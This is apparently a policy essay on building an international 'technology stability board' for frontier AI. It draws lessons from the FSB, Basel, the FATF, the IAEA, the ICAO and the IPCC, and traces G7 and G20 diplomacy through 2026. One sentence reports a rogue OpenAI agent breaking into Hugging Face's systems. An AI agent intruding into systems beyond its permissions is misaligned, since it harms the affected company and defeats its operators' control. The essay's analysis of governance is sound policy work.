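National authorities made most of the worst decisions before 2008. American regulators tolerated reckless mortgage lending, and no Basel standard required them to. This gives defenders of the international system only limited support for copying it, because coordination is supposed to draw attention to weak national supervision before it hurts other countries, and here it largely failed to.

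A better defence is that cooperation achieved more than one would expect from bodies without legal power. *Architects of stability?*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements in February 2006, called the supervisors' achievements "undeniable – and even unexpected", but described the system as a work in progress. Both judgements look fair, given that the financial crisis began about eighteen months later.

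Financial supervision has also improved. Large international banks roughly doubled their core capital ratios in the decade after 2011. They kept lending through the Covid shock of 2020, although governments and central banks supported the economy so heavily that this was not a clean test of the banks' resilience. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, its depositors lost nothing, and no other large European bank failed after it. In Herring's view, the Basel Committee had done surprisingly little until 2009 about how supervisors should handle banks close to insolvency. Even a plan that the Swiss set aside was therefore some progress.

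Nobody can know how many financial crises there would have been without shared rules. Judging by the record, financial supervision seems to make ordinary failures less common and easier to contain, but a disaster still happens every few decades. Governments might reasonably accept a similar record for AI outages or software flaws, but should not accept it for a model that could help start a pandemic.

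### What nuclear, aviation and climate bodies add

Many people have looked to nuclear technology instead. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. Most of those that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also stress the limits of the idea. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the work, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it shows what would not work and why. The gaps in the financial comparison can likewise show what to borrow from elsewhere.

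#### Inspection

The IAEA has its own inspectors, which no international financial body has. They visit nuclear sites, measure material and install cameras and seals. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

Inspectors of AI would need something physical to count. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become manageable if it focused on advanced chips and governments prepared the methods early. However, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a trained model can leak out of a data centre even when all the chips are accounted for.

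The nuclear treaty also exempts the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers from the full inspections that other members must accept, though all five voluntarily let inspectors into some civilian sites. If an AI treaty copied this exemption, the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, would not have to accept full inspections.

#### Accident investigation

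The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries apply them. Finance has rough equivalents of both, but nothing quite like aviation's accident investigations, which look for causes and leave blame to the courts. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated it can take part. Investigators usually publish what they find, so an airline in Chile can learn from a crash in Norway. An AI board could set up something similar fairly cheaply, provided companies had to hand over their records.

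In aviation, countries can also ground an aircraft themselves when they stop trusting its home supervisor. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and dozens of countries had followed by the time the United States did two days later. Those countries could act because aircraft have to land at airports, which governments can close to them. A government would find it harder to ban an AI model, especially one that people had already downloaded.

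#### A shared scientific assessment

Scientists review published research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has no supervisory role. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the basic findings later. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992.

Bank supervisors never needed such a panel, because they already agreed that banks could fail and that capital absorbed losses. Officials working on AI have no similar agreement to start from. Ho and colleagues proposed a similar commission for frontier AI but warned that there was little research on the most advanced systems and that governments might politicise the results. Companies also hold much of the best evidence, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission.

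The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each full round of reports, which is too slow to be useful for AI. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, comes out much faster. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second about a year later. Governments do not have to approve each line, which saves months but makes it easier for ministers to ignore findings they dislike.

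## The G7 as sponsor

Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee, and G20 leaders set up the FSB. Carney's technology stability board would also need a sponsor, meaning a forum of governments that starts a body and gives it a mandate, its first members, deadlines, and staff or money. A sponsor also gives the body somewhere to report, so that senior politicians notice if the work stalls.

The G7 has sponsored financial supervision more than once. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty and no secretariat. The presidency passes to a different member every January, as the G7 Research Group's *France Will Host the 2026 G7 Summit in Evian* (2025) explains. The country holding the presidency hosts the summit, and its officials write the first drafts of what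 the leaders will agree. Because the G7 has no staff of its own, it has to find another organisation to house anything permanent it starts.

### How the G7 founded financial bodies

The G7's leaders created the FATF in Paris in July 1989 and wanted its recommendations by the following April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. Hansard (1990) lists experts from 15 countries on the task force: the G7 plus Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Luxembourg and Switzerland were especially useful members because both had large banking industries and strict secrecy laws. If the G7 alone had tightened its rules, criminals could have moved their money to either country.

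The task force's report came out on 19 April 1990, and the G7's leaders endorsed it that July. According to the FATF's *20 years*, the task force had no secretariat until 1991–92, when it got one at the OECD in Paris. It therefore wrote its first standards with borrowed officials.

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the Financial Stability Forum at a meeting in Bonn in February 1999, according to the Financial Stability Board. The Forum did not need a leaders' summit. The Bank for International Settlements provided the secretariat, and its general manager, Andrew Crockett, became the first chair. At first all the national authorities in the Forum came from the G7, but within months the ministers added Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore.

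China and India waited much longer. China joined the FATF in 2007, 18 years after its founding, and India followed in 2010. Both got seats on the FSB when it replaced the Forum in 2009. The wait did limited damage, since Chinese and Indian banks did little business abroad in 1989 or 1999. But an AI board that started without China would lack some of the leading developers.

### The G7's record on AI

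The G7 began working on AI at its 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Canada and France then started work on the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in June 2020 with 15 members, including India. By June 2025 it had grown to 28 countries and the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes a successful visit to VivaTech 2025 in Paris* (2025). The partnership is good evidence that a G7 project on AI can attract countries outside the G7. But it studies subjects such as data governance and the future of work (The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*) and has never supervised a company.

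#### The Hiroshima Process

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. In October the G7 published a voluntary 11-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, they should, for example, test models for dangers before release, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft and share information about incidents.

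The G7 agreed on the code in about five months, even faster than the FATF produced its first report. It was this fast partly because the code doesn't define how dangerous a model has to be before a company should withhold it.

At first nobody kept track of whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, in which companies fill in a long questionnaire based on the code and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, but Meta did not.

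The reports describe how each organisation looks for risks, protects its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and divides responsibility among its staff. Nobody checks whether the answers are true. If a company writes that outside experts attack each of its models before release, a reader cannot tell whether the experts had two days or two months, whether they tested the model without its safeguards, or whether the company fixed the problems they found. An outright false answer might breach consumer protection law, but a vague one would not.

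The framework still has some value because it gives companies a common set of questions. The OECD has no power to demand evidence for their answers, but a supervisor with legal powers could later ask the same questions and demand it.

#### From risks to adoption

The G7 focused less on the risks of AI after 2023. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) counts 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 summit in Canada, 21 of which dealt with risks. When Canada hosted again in 2025, at Kananaskis, the leaders' AI statement contained 47 commitments, only eight of which recognised any risks. Most of the rest were about getting businesses and governments to use AI.

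Kirton also finds that members keep their promises on AI unusually well, with average compliance of 92% against 78% for all subjects. The AI average covers only four commitments, and some were very easy to keep. In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and members scored 100%. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026), which appeared six months after the 92% figure, gives 74% for commitments on AI and quantum computing. The United States scored 76%, so it has not done noticeably worse than its partners. These scores don't show how members would behave if a promise required them to delay a profitable model.

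### Evian, June 2026

The G7's leaders met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026, a few days after the US order that shut down two of Anthropic's models. On the last day they had a working lunch with the heads of about a dozen technology companies. According to Kirton, company heads had joined G7 leaders in a formal session only once before, at a meeting with internet companies in 2011.

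The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The French hosts also invited smaller developers, such as Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). At least one company from every G7 member attended, which Bitter sees as a sign that the other six members wanted to depend less on the United States (*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026).

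#### The call for a US-led coalition

The lunch was private, and most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI's briefing and from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. By these accounts, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI (The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He wanted to exclude China, and Quartz (2026) reports that he also asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China.

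Altman's proposal was closer to the financial model. He asked for an international forum where countries could cooperate, and which would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the forum would be for democratic countries and that the United States would lead it. So all three companies wanted American leadership, but they proposed different bodies.

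Standards would probably not be accepted globally if China had no part in writing them. PYMNTS compares the coalition to a NATO for AI, which is a fair description of Amodei's version. An alliance against rivals needs to keep secrets from them, so it would work differently from the FSB, which relies on getting rivals to talk to each other.

According to Lehane, Carney compared Altman's forum to the FSB at the lunch (Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*), about three months before he publicly proposed a technology stability board. He also reportedly agreed that the United States could take the lead. Yet earlier that month his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Canada seems to want both influence over American AI and a way to manage without it.

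#### Standards in exchange for access

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Lehane described common standards as a route to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". On this account, a country that adopted the standards could expect to keep buying American AI, which would give governments a much stronger reason to join than the Hiroshima code did. The arrangement resembles the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, except that the US government would probably decide who qualified.

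The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. The US government restored access to both Anthropic models by the start of July, but a trusted partner that lost access again could appeal only if the scheme allowed it.

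The companies had their own reasons to want a deal. Anthropic had just lost two products overnight, and Kirton adds that large technology firms would rather meet one set of rules than eight. These motives do not make the proposals bad, since banks also wanted common capital rules when their rivals had looser ones. But a company that gains from common standards may still want weak ones.

#### What the leaders wrote down

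The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors and companies. They asked the G7's existing group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice, and they encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement as partner countries.

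Bitter quotes another commitment, which is not in that statement, to share data and work towards impartial evaluations and common methods of assessing AI models. This is much closer to what an AI board would do. Even so, the G7 left Evian without founding anything, and its paragraph on AI looks thin beside the instructions it gave earlier bodies:

| | FATF, 1989 | Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | Hiroshima Process, 2023 | Evian paragraph on AI, 2026 |
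|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Recommend better measures against money laundering | Find weaknesses across the financial system | Discuss generative AI | Discuss AI's risks and opportunities; share information on cyber threats |
| First members | 15 countries and the European Commission | G7 authorities and international bodies | G7 governments | Existing G7 groups |
| Deadline | April 1990 | First meeting in spring 1999 | End of 2023 | None |
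| Staff | Borrowed officials, later an OECD secretariat | Secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements | Help from the OECD | None added |
| Reports to | G7 leaders | G7 finance ministers and governors | G7 leaders | Not specified |

### Canada's talks with its partners

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September 2026, eight days after Carney's interview with Bloomberg, that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about a technology stability board. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

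Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. This goes well beyond the role of the FSB, which does not examine banks. Evaluating models would require engineers, a lot of computing power and early access to products that companies keep secret. The OECD could easily house a small secretariat, but it has no laboratory for testing frontier models.

The G7 could get around this by letting national institutes do the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute might test a model for hacking abilities while Japan's institute tested it in Japanese, and the board would compare the results. That would fit the FSB model better and cost much less. It would also depend on the American government, which has reportedly told companies to withhold models from the British institute.

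Solomon was still calling for a board on 3 December, Karadeglija reported, so more than two months of talks had evidently not produced one.

### A small club that depends on Washington

Seven governments can agree on a short text in a few months, as they did on the Hiroshima code. Between them they have legal authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere, though few of them have used it to set up an AI supervisor. They also share intelligence and have long worked together. Before the Kananaskis summit, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) argued in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that Canada should use the G7 because it had made some headway there.

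Kirton argues that the United States needs its partners too, because American officials want to protect their computer systems and stay ahead of China, and can do neither without help from allies. This is plausible for cybersecurity, since an attack on American banks may start on a server in Germany. It is less convincing for access to models, because Washington showed with the June order that it can act first and consult later.

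#### Starting small without China

Supporters of a G7 board can point out that the FATF and the Financial Stability Forum both started without China and admitted it later. The G7 could do the same for AI and invite other useful countries at the outset, as it invited Switzerland and Luxembourg in 1989. The Netherlands and South Korea would be obvious choices because of their role in making chips. India would be another because it was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI and a guest at Evian.

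Including China would be harder than it was in finance. The FATF's founders had no interest in keeping Chinese banks small, so China could join without a change in the FATF's purpose. A coalition that coordinated limits on chip exports to China could hardly admit China later unless it dropped one of its main activities. If the G7 wants to be able to include China, it should leave export controls to another group and give the board a narrower job, such as comparing tests and passing on warnings.

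Without China, the board members' institutes could still examine Chinese models that anyone can download, but only after release. They would learn nothing about models that Chinese companies kept private. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said after the lunch that a democracy should hold second place in AI and that this was "not true today". By his account, the G7 would be leaving out the country with the second-strongest AI industry.

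#### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027, two weeks after it hosts the G20 summit in Miami. The G7 Research Group expects this to give the Trump administration considerable authority over the agenda, format and political message of both summits. American officials will decide whether AI supervision gets a session at the 2027 G7 summit, which guests to invite and what goes into the first draft of the leaders' text. Canada can raise its proposal for a board, but it cannot get the board into that text if the United States objects.

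The G7 Research Group also observes that the other leaders seem increasingly willing to bend the G7's usual practices to keep the United States involved. They have reason to worry, because in 2018 President Trump withdrew his support for the Charlevoix summit's communiqué within hours of leaving, after a quarrel with Canada's prime minister about trade.

An American presidency could also help. The US is the only G7 member that has forced a leading developer to withdraw a frontier model, and a board would start with far more influence if the US wanted it rather than merely tolerated it. At Evian, American officials discussed leading an effort on global AI standards, and in July the White House was reviewing a plan for an American standards body. If anything results in 2027, it will therefore most likely be a US-led coalition of trusted partners. Canada might get its board as part of that coalition,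 with less independence than the FSB has.

A smaller first step would be to commission a report. The Financial Stability Forum grew out of one that the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors commissioned from one person, Tietmeyer. At Evian the leaders asked the same kinds of officials to discuss AI. Those officials could commission a similar report on frontier models, with a deadline and a list of countries to consult. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, might agree because it would commit him to very little. Finance ministers have no authority over AI companies, so whoever wrote the report would also need to involve the AI ministries and testing institutes.

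If the United States blocks the idea, Canada could try again in January 2028, when the presidency passes to Britain, which has the most experienced public testing institute in the G7. But January 2028 is more than a year away, and Solomon calls the matter urgent.

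## The G20 as sponsor

The G20 founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney wants to copy for AI, and unlike the G7 it includes China. But the United States has presided over the G20 since December 2025, and in September it asked the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain presides in 2027, so Canada need not wait until 2028 for a more sympathetic chair.

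### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, first chaired by Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin. National leaders began meeting as the G20 in November 2008.

The G20's work runs on two tracks. On the finance track, finance ministers and central bank governors meet several times a year, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) reports to them. The sherpa track covers everything else, including trade, health and digital policy. It is named after the leaders' personal envoys, who negotiate the leaders' declaration.

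AI mostly falls on the sherpa track, which is a disadvantage for Carney's plan. On the finance track, much the same institutions cover much the same subjects every year, so somebody notices if the FSB is late with a report. The sherpa track changes more with each presidency's interests. If a technology stability board reported to AI ministers, the next presidency might not schedule a meeting of those ministers.

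Like the G7, the G20 has no secretariat and depends on whichever country presides. It works by consensus, but when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members issued a declaration without it. President Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The other members could also issue a declaration on frontier AI without the United States, but it would not cover most of the leading developers.

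### London, April 2009

The G20's leaders replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the FSB at their London summit on 2 April 2009, which Britain chaired. The Forum had 12 member countries and territories. In March it had invited the 11 G20 countries that were not yet members to join, along with Spain and the European Commission, so the leaders confirmed a membership that officials had settled.

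They also gave the new board more to do. It would look for weaknesses in the financial system, review the work of the standard setters, help set up supervisory colleges and run early-warning exercises with the IMF. The leaders told it to report on progress to finance ministers that November. The FSB kept the Forum's chair, Mario Draghi, and its secretariat in Basel. It held its first meeting in June.

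The crisis made this possible, since world trade shrank by more than a tenth in 2009 and every member was suffering. But the leaders also had a working organisation to enlarge and officials with legal powers to send to it. China, India and Brazil wanted seats, and the rich countries wanted their help, including money for the IMF. No country had to ratify a treaty. Even so, France and China disagreed over whether the summit should endorse a list of tax havens. China objected because of Hong Kong and Macau, and the leaders agreed only to take note of the list.

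Few of these conditions hold for AI:

| Condition | Finance in 2009 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared emergency | All members were losing trade and jobs | Worrying incidents, but no common disaster |
| Organisation to build on | A ten-year-old forum with a secretariat | A network of testing institutes without China |
| Officials with powers | Central banks and supervisors | Few outside the EU and China |
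| Something to offer new members | Seats at a table that already mattered | Perhaps access to warnings and test results |
| American position | Supported the new board | Opposes new bodies to oversee AI |

AI incidents are getting more serious. This year a rogue OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The break-in frightened people in the industry, but voters did not lose their savings because of it.

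The G20's broad membership is also a drawback for sharing sensitive warnings. A warning that a new model can break into banking software would go to Russia and China as well as to Canada. Members might share testing methods and lessons from past incidents in the G20 and keep urgent warnings for a smaller group.

### The G20's record on AI before 2026

In June 2019, at a summit in Osaka, the G20's leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from ones the OECD had adopted a month earlier. Governments agreed that AI should be fair, transparent, secure and safe, and that the people who develop and run it should be accountable. China, Russia and the first Trump administration all signed up. But the principles are not binding, and the G20 set up no peer review to check whether anyone followed them.

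Later presidencies added to this but built little. At New Delhi in 2023 the leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI, so the American position in 2026 departed less from earlier G20 policy than it may appear.

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. Its main concern was that African countries lacked computing power, training and data in their own languages, and it launched an AI for Africa initiative to help. This is a reasonable priority for a country with no frontier developer. It also suggests that many G20 members would judge an AI board partly by whether it helped them get the technology. The FSB never had to meet a similar demand to help countries get more banks.

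### The American request and the Carolina Principles

The G20's technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Rozen reported that a White House official told Reuters before the meeting that the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development. Stan (2026) observes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the request concerned institutions more than rules, because without new bodies there would be nobody to write rules the Americans disliked.

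The ministers unanimously agreed on a joint statement and on the non-binding Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who hosted the meeting with White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He said that all 20 countries had agreed, though the ministers wrote only on behalf of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

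Most of the principles concern research funding, faster permits and getting technology from laboratories to customers. The part on rules, in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), comes down to this:

- Governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector, where appropriate.
- They should write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
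- When they consider a rule, they should count the cost of delaying a useful technology.

*US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, says the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the adopted text contains no such clause. In the text, the ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". They also support voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of good practice.

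The principles therefore have the tone and emphasis the United States wanted, but they do not ban new institutions. The European Union, which already has an AI Office, could hardly have signed such a ban. A board modelled on the FSB would fit the text fairly well, since its members would keep their sovereignty and cooperate voluntarily. In the accompanying G20 (2026) statement, the ministers encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is much of what the testing institutes do.

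Other parts of the statement are less helpful to Carney. The ministers affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. Competition may work for price and quality, but not for harm to strangers, which customers have little reason to consider.

China also accepted the text, though it and the United States evidently wanted quite different things from it. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI standards, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 第一财经.

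#### Canada's position

According to Rozen, Canadian officials went to Chapel Hill to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Asked about the American campaign the next day, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country's responsibility was to protect Canadians "on our own terms" (Hemmadi 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*).

Carney called publicly for a technology stability board 12 days after the ministers finished. This was consistent with the principles Canada had agreed to, which leave room for such a board. But Canada was asking for something the G20's president had just urged everyone to avoid, and doing so during a trade war with the United States. Solomon's phrase also doesn't quite match Carney's proposal, because a country that wants to protect its citizens on its own terms needs a national law, while creating a board requires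 persuading other countries.

### The case for using existing regulators

Kratsios argued in Chapel Hill that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). But IANS reported that he gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules, because existing aviation rules did not suit large-scale deliveries.

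Much of this is sensible. A medicines regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a new AI ministry would, and can already order hospitals to stop using it. Delay can also do harm. If a system for reading scans would save 500 lives a year and a regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it, 1,000 people die because of the delay, and most of their families never learn why. Officials usually get more blame for a harmful approval than for a harmful delay, so it is useful to make them count both kinds of harm.

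Rules for AI also go out of date quickly, and thresholds based on training compute have begun to do so. International bodies are harder to get rid of, and the Bank for International Settlements has long outlived its original purpose. In Chapel Hill, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. That is probably a good starting point for most uses of AI.

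Sector-by-sector supervision is poorly suited to the models themselves. Hospital and bank regulators each oversee their own sector, but in most countries no authority examines a frontier model before its developer releases it to every sector at once. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, waiting for actual harm would mean waiting for an outbreak. Under the ministers' own test, new rules belong where existing law leaves a gap, and this looks like one. American officials encountered it in June, when they had to resort to export controls.

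Commercial interests also complicate the argument. Insurance Journal noted that the American goals largely match the thinking of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked G20 officials in his video address to set up safety tests for AI systems.

While the Trump administration urged other countries not to create AI regulators, it was still debating whether to set up a body for frontier AI like FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI and opposed a new regulator. A White House spokesperson called the report of divisions fake news. In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen argues that the United States is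 ending up with many of the same guardrails as Europe anyway.

### Trump's reasons and the "morally binding" accord

Trump's own argument is mostly about China. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he refused to sign an order on reviewing frontier models because, he said, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and he did not want to endanger that lead. The version he signed in June was voluntary and gave the government 30 days to review a model.

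On 29 September he promised not to limit AI's development and rejected calls for guardrails. He described a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he made clear he did not want to cooperate much further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

It is rational for the leader of a race to refuse rules that it believes will slow it more than its rival, as the payoff table for military AI showed. The argument is weaker against a common rule that slows both, and weaker still against a rule that catches dangerous flaws without slowing anyone much. It also depends on the United States suffering little of the harm if an American model goes wrong.

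That same day Trump and the heads of several companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies promised to:

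- put "robust internal controls" in place
- work with an independent external auditor to check that the controls work
- set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports.

Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Under the accord, these steps could later become law.

The design resembles what American law has required for listed companies' accounts since 2002, after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. Those companies must also have internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But their auditors follow published standards, and a public board inspects the auditors and can bar them. Auditors of AI companies have no agreed standard for a safe model, and under the accord each company's own directors evaluate the findings.

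In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that recent hacking incidents made it risky to rely so heavily on self-policing.

Self-policing sometimes works. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord also covers nearly all the leading American developers, which no legally binding international agreement does. An optimist could see it as a first step toward national supervision. If Congress set a standard for the auditors and gave the overseers legal powers, the United States would have an authority that could represent it on an international board. As it stands, the accord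 gives other governments, such as Canada's or Kenya's, no right to see the auditors' findings.

### The FSB's work on AI

While the United States was arguing against new bodies, the FSB, an existing one, was already working on AI. In October 2025 it published a report on how financial authorities monitor the use of AI. Most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring. They lacked common definitions, so figures were hard to compare across countries, and they often could not tell how much a bank depended on a particular AI service. The FSB was especially concerned that many financial firms rely on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models.

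On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 draft "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, prepared for the American presidency of the G20. It published the public's responses on 6 August. The work is consistent with the American position, because the FSB is an existing body and the practices are for a single sector.

In his letter to finance ministers on 31 August, the day before the Chapel Hill meeting opened, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned about cyber risk, called for safe model release and raised a danger to investors. He wrote that share prices, particularly those of AI companies, looked stretched, and that more people were buying shares with borrowed money, which could make a fall worse. The FSB (2026) added that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". By 12 October it had a programme of work on AI and on stablecoins,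 which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. Bailey (2026) described this work in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* before the ministers met in Bangkok.

#### Banks that use AI, and companies that make it

This supervision covers banks, not AI developers. If a bank uses a frontier model to spot fraudulent payments, its supervisor can ask who is responsible for the model, how the bank checked it and what happens to payments if it goes offline. If the answers are inadequate, the supervisor can make the bank stop using the model. The supervisor generally cannot ask the developer what the model did in tests for biological weapons or delay the release of the next version.

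Some financial authorities have slightly wider powers, under rules on important suppliers. Under an EU law in force since January 2025, financial supervisors can inspect technology companies on which many banks depend. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's Treasury can designate critical suppliers in a similar way. If enough banks came to depend on one developer's models, supervisors could demand information from it directly. But they would be checking whether the service was reliable enough for banks, which would not show that the model was safe.

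#### Could the G20 widen the remit?

The FSB's members could change its charter by consensus, and the G20's leaders could endorse the change. The practical obstacles are larger than the legal ones. Central bankers know little about testing AI models, and most officials with that expertise have no seat on the FSB. Adding AI ministries and testing institutes would double the size of some delegations and distract the FSB from the next financial crisis. The United States could also block the change.

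The FSB has stretched its mandate once before without changing it, under its then chair, Mark Carney. In 2015 the G20's finance ministers asked it to consider the financial risks of climate change. The FSB set up a task force led by the businessman Michael Bloomberg, which in 2017 recommended what companies should tell investors about those risks. The recommendations were voluntary and applied to oil companies and manufacturers as well as banks, on the grounds that investors and lenders needed the information. Britain and other countries later made such reporting compulsory for large companies.

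A similar task force could recommend what frontier developers should tell the banks and investors that rely on them, such as how they test their models, which serious incidents they have had and how much notice they give before withdrawing a service. Finance ministers could commission it without creating a new institution, and it could start in months because it would use existing people and practices. It would do far less than Carney wants, since its members could not test models or delay releases, just as the climate task force could not order oil companies to cut production. The Trump administration might also dislike the precedent, given its hostility to climate policy.

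### Miami, 14 and 15 December 2026

The G20 leaders meet at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. The Star reported that the Carolina Principles are up for formal adoption there. According to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), one of the summit's three themes is innovation through technology, including support for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

The leaders may argue more about other subjects than about AI at the Miami summit. In the summer, the United States was trying to narrow the agenda to subjects such as immigration, crime, terrorism and "fair trade", according to two delegation members cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources* (Patrick, 2026). One of them complained that the Americans saw the summit as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump with China's president, Xi Jinping.

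On 4 December negotiators still disagreed about parts of the draft declaration, a Russian diplomat told the state news agency РИА Новости (*При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). The main dispute reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia is over trade. The United States wants to rewrite world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and other members object (Базанов and Костина, *Заключить контакт*, 2026).

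This makes it harder for Canada to get a board into the text, since a government can ask for only so many favours and Canada is also worried about tariffs. It could instead ask for a one-sentence instruction to the FSB to report on frontier AI in 2027, together with the testing institutes. That would create no institution and would commit the United States to very little. If Canada fails to get that, it could still try to keep out any new wording against AI bodies, which governments would cite against the board for years.

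#### Britain in 2027

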